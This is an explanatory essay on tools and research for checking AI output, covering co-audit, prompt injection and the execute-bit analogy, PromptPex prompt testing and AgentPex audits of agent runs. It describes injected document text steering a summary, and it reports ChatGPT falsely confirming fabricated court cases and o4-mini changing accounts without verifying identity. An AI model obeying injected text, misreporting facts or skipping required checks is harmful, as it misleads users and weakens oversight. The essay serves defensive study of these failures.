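In *Co-audit*, Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues (2023) named this kind of work "co-audit", meaning the use of tools to help a person double-check what an AI system produced. The paper, which has twelve authors including Zorn, came out of a one-day workshop at Microsoft. *Co-audit* describes working with AI as a cycle in which the user writes a prompt, gets a response and audits it. The audit may show that the response is right or wrong, or that the user asked for the wrong thing. The paper's two main examples are Liu's translated steps and ColDeco.

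One of the paper's ten principles is not to rely on the model alone to check its own output. A lawyer asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had cited were real, and it wrongly answered that they were. The lawyer included them in a court filing, and the judge imposed a fine.

Several of the other principles are about directing the user's attention. A tool should highlight the parts most likely to be wrong, link each part of the output to the request or source behind it, and cite reliable sources. It should use visuals as well as text, let the user choose between several answers, and teach people to write better prompts. The authors recommend involving a second person and using existing tools for checking human work. ExceLint would qualify, since it looks for irregular formulas whether a person or an AI wrote them. The last principle is that a tool should be worth the time people spend on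 it each week.

These principles came from discussion, and the team did not test them as a set. Separate evidence supports some of them. For example, Spatharioti and colleagues found that colouring low-confidence numbers in a model's output helped people spot wrong information faster.

Gordon and colleagues also warn that checking tools can fail. If a tool takes too much effort to use, people will stop using it, and the four rounds of splitting in ColDeco show how quickly the effort can grow. If a tool seems reliable, people may assume that any output it passes is correct. An attacker who knows what a tool checks for can also design errors that it will miss, much as COVERT and TrojanPuzzle hide insecure code from scanners. Over time, people who depend on such tools may get worse at judging the output themselves. The authors suggest, among other remedies, that a tool should show users which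 kinds of error it can detect.

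## Zorn's case for giving AI software the guarantees of ordinary software

Co-audit tools need a person to use them, but a language model built into a company's product may handle thousands of requests a day without anyone reading its answers. Emery Berger and Zorn wrote about such systems in *AI Software Should be More Like Plain Old Software*, an April 2024 post on the blog Computer Architecture Today. They use "AI software" to mean any program that calls a language model while it runs, and "plain old software" to mean everything else. They argue that AI software gives up the guarantees of robustness, privacy and security that researchers spent decades developing for ordinary software.

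### Prompt injection and the execute bit

Their main example is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model reads. Many older attacks, including the heap spraying that NOZZLE detects, also get a computer to treat data as code. Hardware designers guard against them with an "execute bit", which marks whether the processor may run what is stored in a region of memory. The processor does not run anything in a region marked as data, whatever the data contains.

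A prompt has no such mark. If a program sends a model the instruction "summarize this document" followed by the document, the model receives both as one sequence of tokens, so a line in the document telling the model to call a product safe may shape the summary. Separating instructions from data is also harder than in hardware, because a processor can copy data without running it, but a model can't summarize a document without letting its words influence the output.

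### Three new layers

Berger and Zorn want researchers to redesign the stack of hardware and software that programs run on. They propose three layers between a prompt and the model:

- The inference engine runs the model. It takes the text so far and produces the next token, much as a processor executes the next instruction.
- The AI controller limits which tokens the model may produce at each step, as an operating system can block certain instructions.
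- The prompt runtime assembles the final prompt, for example by adding documents from a search, and then reads and checks the answer.

Suppose a program needs the model's answer in JSON, a common format for passing data between programs, and the answer must start with a curly bracket. The model might give the word "Sure" a probability of 70% and the bracket 20%. The controller rules out "Sure" and every other token that would break the format, and the model picks from the rest. A controller can also ensure that a quotation is exact by allowing only tokens that continue a passage in the source document, though the quotation may still be misleading out of context.

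### A program in one sentence

Berger and Zorn illustrate the difficulty with a very short program. A user gives a chatbot a research paper and asks for five people at an organisation, such as a university, who would want to read it. This works well enough in a chat, because the user knows that a model's output can be false and can check whether the five people exist and study anything related. But if a university ran the same request on every new paper, someone would have to check every list, which would defeat the purpose of automating it.

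Berger and Zorn's first remedy is to specify what the output should be and check that it matches. Ordinary code could easily count the names and look them up in a staff directory, but no formula can determine whether someone would be interested in a paper. For such questions, they look to AutoMan, an earlier project that paid online workers to answer questions and used statistics to decide when to trust the answers. They suggest using similar statistics for language models and having several models each check a different aspect of the answer.

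But agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement between people. DieHard gave each copy of a program its own memory layout so that the copies wouldn't all fail in the same way, but language models learn from much of the same text, so they may well make the same mistake.

The second remedy is a standard interface, which allows the layers on either side of it to change independently. Instruction sets such as x86 have done this for processors for over 40 years. Berger and Zorn suggest an interface that lets the calling program intervene before the model generates each token. Microsoft's AI Controller Interface, then newly released, was an attempt at such an interface.

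All three layers exist in some form in 2026, but the token-by-token standard has not been widely adopted. Many companies use vLLM, an open-source inference engine that Berger and Zorn mentioned. Controllers exist mainly as a feature of other products. Developers can ask the big model providers for output in a given JSON format, but usually can't intervene at each token. Prompt runtimes have developed into the frameworks that run agents. Standardisation has gone furthest with the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024 and OpenAI and Google later adopted. It governs how a model's software connects to outside tools and data, but does not control what the model writes. None of these layers separates instructions from data inside a prompt as the execute bit does in memory.

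### Why prompts are harder to engineer than code

In October 2024, Zorn and three co-authors argued in *Prompts are Programs* (Guy, de Halleux and colleagues, 2024) that a prompt inside a product does the job of a function in ordinary code, taking an input, transforming it and returning an output. The prompt therefore needs testing, debugging and maintenance like any other part of the software, but the existing tools for these don't carry over directly.

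One reason is that the same prompt can give different results each time, even on the same model. Another is that developers often switch models, to save money or because a better one has come out, and a prompt that worked on the old model may fail on the new one. Guy and colleagues therefore expect prompts to need continuous adjustment. They also point out that people who aren't programmers can write prompts, so many who write this new kind of program will have no training in making software robust.

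*Prompts Are Programs Too!* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found much the same in interviews with 20 developers who had built software around prompts. Experienced programmers usually have a good sense of how their code will behave, but these developers lacked that sense for their prompts, even after writing dozens. One said of predicting a model's behaviour, "I have never been confident", and others disagreed about whether putting examples in a prompt helps. Another got shorter explanations of code by telling the model that sixth graders don't like reading.

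Liang and colleagues also identified a difference between prompts and ordinary software that matters for Zorn's approach. In ordinary software, the requirements are separate from the code, so a tester can check the code against them, but a prompt serves as both. When the output is wrong, the developer often can't tell which words caused it, or whether the prompt is at fault at all.

Some of the 20 developers came from the researchers' contacts, and the models the developers used have since improved. But the study was not designed to support Zorn's view, and it included people from universities, start-ups and large companies.

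### PromptPex

Zorn's group put the idea into practice in a tool called PromptPex. Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues (2025), in *PromptPex*, explain it with a prompt that gives a model a sentence and one word from it, and asks for the word's part of speech as a short tag, such as NN for a noun. If none of the listed tags fits, the model should return "Unknown", and if it is unable to tag the word, "CantAnswer". (It is not obvious how these two cases differ.)

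PromptPex works in four steps, using OpenAI's GPT-4o for all but the third:

1. It extracts rules from the prompt about what counts as valid input and what any output must look like. One output rule here is that the model must return the tag and no other text.
2. It writes test inputs for each output rule, and more for the opposite of each rule, to tempt the model into breaking it. For example, it tests the word "play", which can be a noun or a verb, because a model might return two tags.
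3. It runs the tests on several models.
4. It judges whether each output complies with the original prompt.

The first step is useful even without the others because it shows the developer how a model interprets the prompt. In the example, the extracted rules required a single word, although the prompt never ruled out compounds such as "ice cream". Running the prompt exposed another ambiguity. Despite the instruction "Return only the part of speech tag", GPT-4o sometimes added an explanation, perhaps because it interpreted the instruction as "the tag, and not the full name of the part of speech". The older GPT-3.5 Turbo often put "Output:" before the tag, which could break a program that expects the tag alone.

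To evaluate PromptPex, the team compared its tests with those GPT-4o wrote when given detailed instructions to test a prompt. They considered tests better if they produced more rule-breaking output. Across eight prompts and four models, PromptPex's tests produced on average 5.5% more such failures. PromptPex did better on every model, and its advantage was clearest on GPT-4o mini, the most capable of the four, which rarely failed GPT-4o's tests. In a 2026 revision, the team extended the comparison to 22 prompts, and PromptPex again did better on each of four models.

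The improvement is modest, and a developer learns less from a failure if the input was not valid. In one PromptPex test, for example, the model must give the part of speech of the invented word "shenative". The team praises such tests as creative and valid, but elsewhere says that made-up words fall outside the prompt's valid input. The team also ran each test only once per model in the eight-prompt experiment, so the results don't show how much the output varies from run to run. That variation was one of the main reasons for treating prompts as a special case.

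PromptPex tests whether an output follows the prompt's rules, not whether it is correct. The judge is given the prompt and the output but not the input, so a model that wrongly tags "aura" as an adjective passes because its output is a single tag from the list. The judge, GPT-4o, can also be wrong, and because it also generated the rules and the tests, it may repeat its own misreadings. The team tried replacing the judge with ordinary code, but this failed for open-ended tasks such as rewriting a paragraph more clearly, where code could check only superficial features such as whether the names were still there. PromptPex is also exposed to prompt injection because it takes other people's prompts as input. The team filters out malicious text but still lists injection as a risk.

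The released tool can check more than compliance. According to Microsoft's documentation, it can have a model write the expected answer for each test and compare outputs with that answer, though the comparison is only as reliable as the model that wrote the answers. According to GitHub's *Models CLI now auto-generates test cases and an evaluator* (2025), the company has built the PromptPex method into its command-line tool for working with models, so developers can generate such tests with one command.

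### Checking whole runs of an agent

An agent may take dozens of steps, so a test of one prompt and one answer covers little of what it does. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) used a tool called AgentPex to extend the method to agents. It extracts rules from the agent's instructions, then has a language model check them against the full record of what the agent did. They applied it to 424 runs of simulated customer service for airlines, shops and phone companies, using three models.

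In one run, a customer with seven flight bookings asked the agent to cancel the duplicates. The agent cancelled the right two, and the benchmark gave it full marks. AgentPex found that several times the agent had written to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which its instructions forbade. It also flagged the agent for never checking that the cancellations had gone through. That check was part of a plan AgentPex had predicted, so it is less clear that skipping it broke a rule.

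Of 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect result, 48 contained at least one procedural violation. Most of the violations that AgentPex found across all of Claude's runs looked harmless, such as sending a message and a tool call together. More seriously, o4-mini changed an account without verifying the customer's identity in seven instances. The team checked 13 reported violations by hand and agreed with all of them, but these came only from the phone-company runs. They did not test whether the judge would give the same verdicts a second time.

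AgentPex does not replace checking the result. When the team used its score for output rules to predict which runs had failed, a cut-off of 65 out of 100 identified only 48% of the failures.

The three models are old, and newer ones follow instructions better. OpenAI has measured how well its models comply with its Model Spec, the company's written rules for their behaviour, and found that compliance generally improved from one generation to the next. The later GPT-5 models it tested still scored only in the mid-to-high 80s, so putting a rule in a prompt still does not guarantee that a model will follow it. Developers can instead enforce a rule such as identity verification with ordinary code that blocks changes to an account until the check is complete. Sharma and colleagues recommend separating rules that code can check exactly from those that need judgment, such as a ban on subjective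 comments.

### Correctness or fitness for purpose

Kang and Shaw (2024), in *tl;dr*, cite Berger and Zorn and agree that making language models as predictable and reliable as ordinary software will take a lot of work. They recommend similar measures, including clear statements of what a component requires and checks on what it produces. But they doubt that strict correctness is a sensible goal. They argue that if developers could specify exactly what they wanted from a model, they wouldn't need the model. Many ordinary systems also lack a precise specification, and people judge them by whether they are good enough for the job.

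Kang and Shaw judge whether a system is good enough by how bad a failure would be and how closely people supervise it. By that standard, the program that finds readers for a paper may not need a person to check it, because the university could accept some mistakes if a wrong name only means that a professor gets an unwanted email. The program would need much more checking if it chose the experts who decide whether a journal publishes the paper.

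Software can also meet its specification and still cause an accident. In 1993 a Lufthansa plane overran a wet runway in Warsaw, and two people died. The plane's software was designed to allow reverse thrust only once the wheels were turning fast enough, but they were sliding on the water. Kang and Shaw cite a National Academies study that attributed only 3% of software accidents to bugs, and the rest to misunderstood requirements and poor usability. PromptPex doesn't solve this problem, because it can't test for a rule that the developer forgot to put in the prompt.

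Berger and Zorn disagree with Kang and Shaw less than the titles of the two pieces suggest. Berger and Zorn accept that existing mathematics can't express whether a summary is faithful to the original, so they turn to statistics. But they are more ambitious than Kang and Shaw, hoping that AI software will eventually be more robust and secure than the software it replaces.

One could object that a language model isn't software in the usual sense. Nobody wrote its behaviour line by line, so there is no faulty line to find, and proving something about the code that runs the model guarantees little about what the model will write. Kang and Shaw answer similar worries by pointing out that engineers have long built reliable systems from unreliable parts, using methods such as redundancy and runtime checks. Barke and Murali compare a model's random choice of tokens to a garbage collector. A programmer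 can't predict when the collector will run, but can rely on it never to recycle memory that the program still needs. Similarly, a system could let an agent plan its work freely but make it impossible for the agent to delete a file it doesn't own.

This works only where a rule has an exact test. A cooking agent that must never use rotten food needs a model to decide what is rotten, and that model can be wrong. Even a rule that looks exact may depend on how the system records events. Suppose a rule forbids taking control of a file twice without releasing it in between. An agent takes a file, then hands the work to a sub-agent, which takes it too. The agents followed the rule if the system logs the first agent's release at the handover, but broke it if the system logs that release only after the sub-agent has finished, even though they did the same things in both cases.
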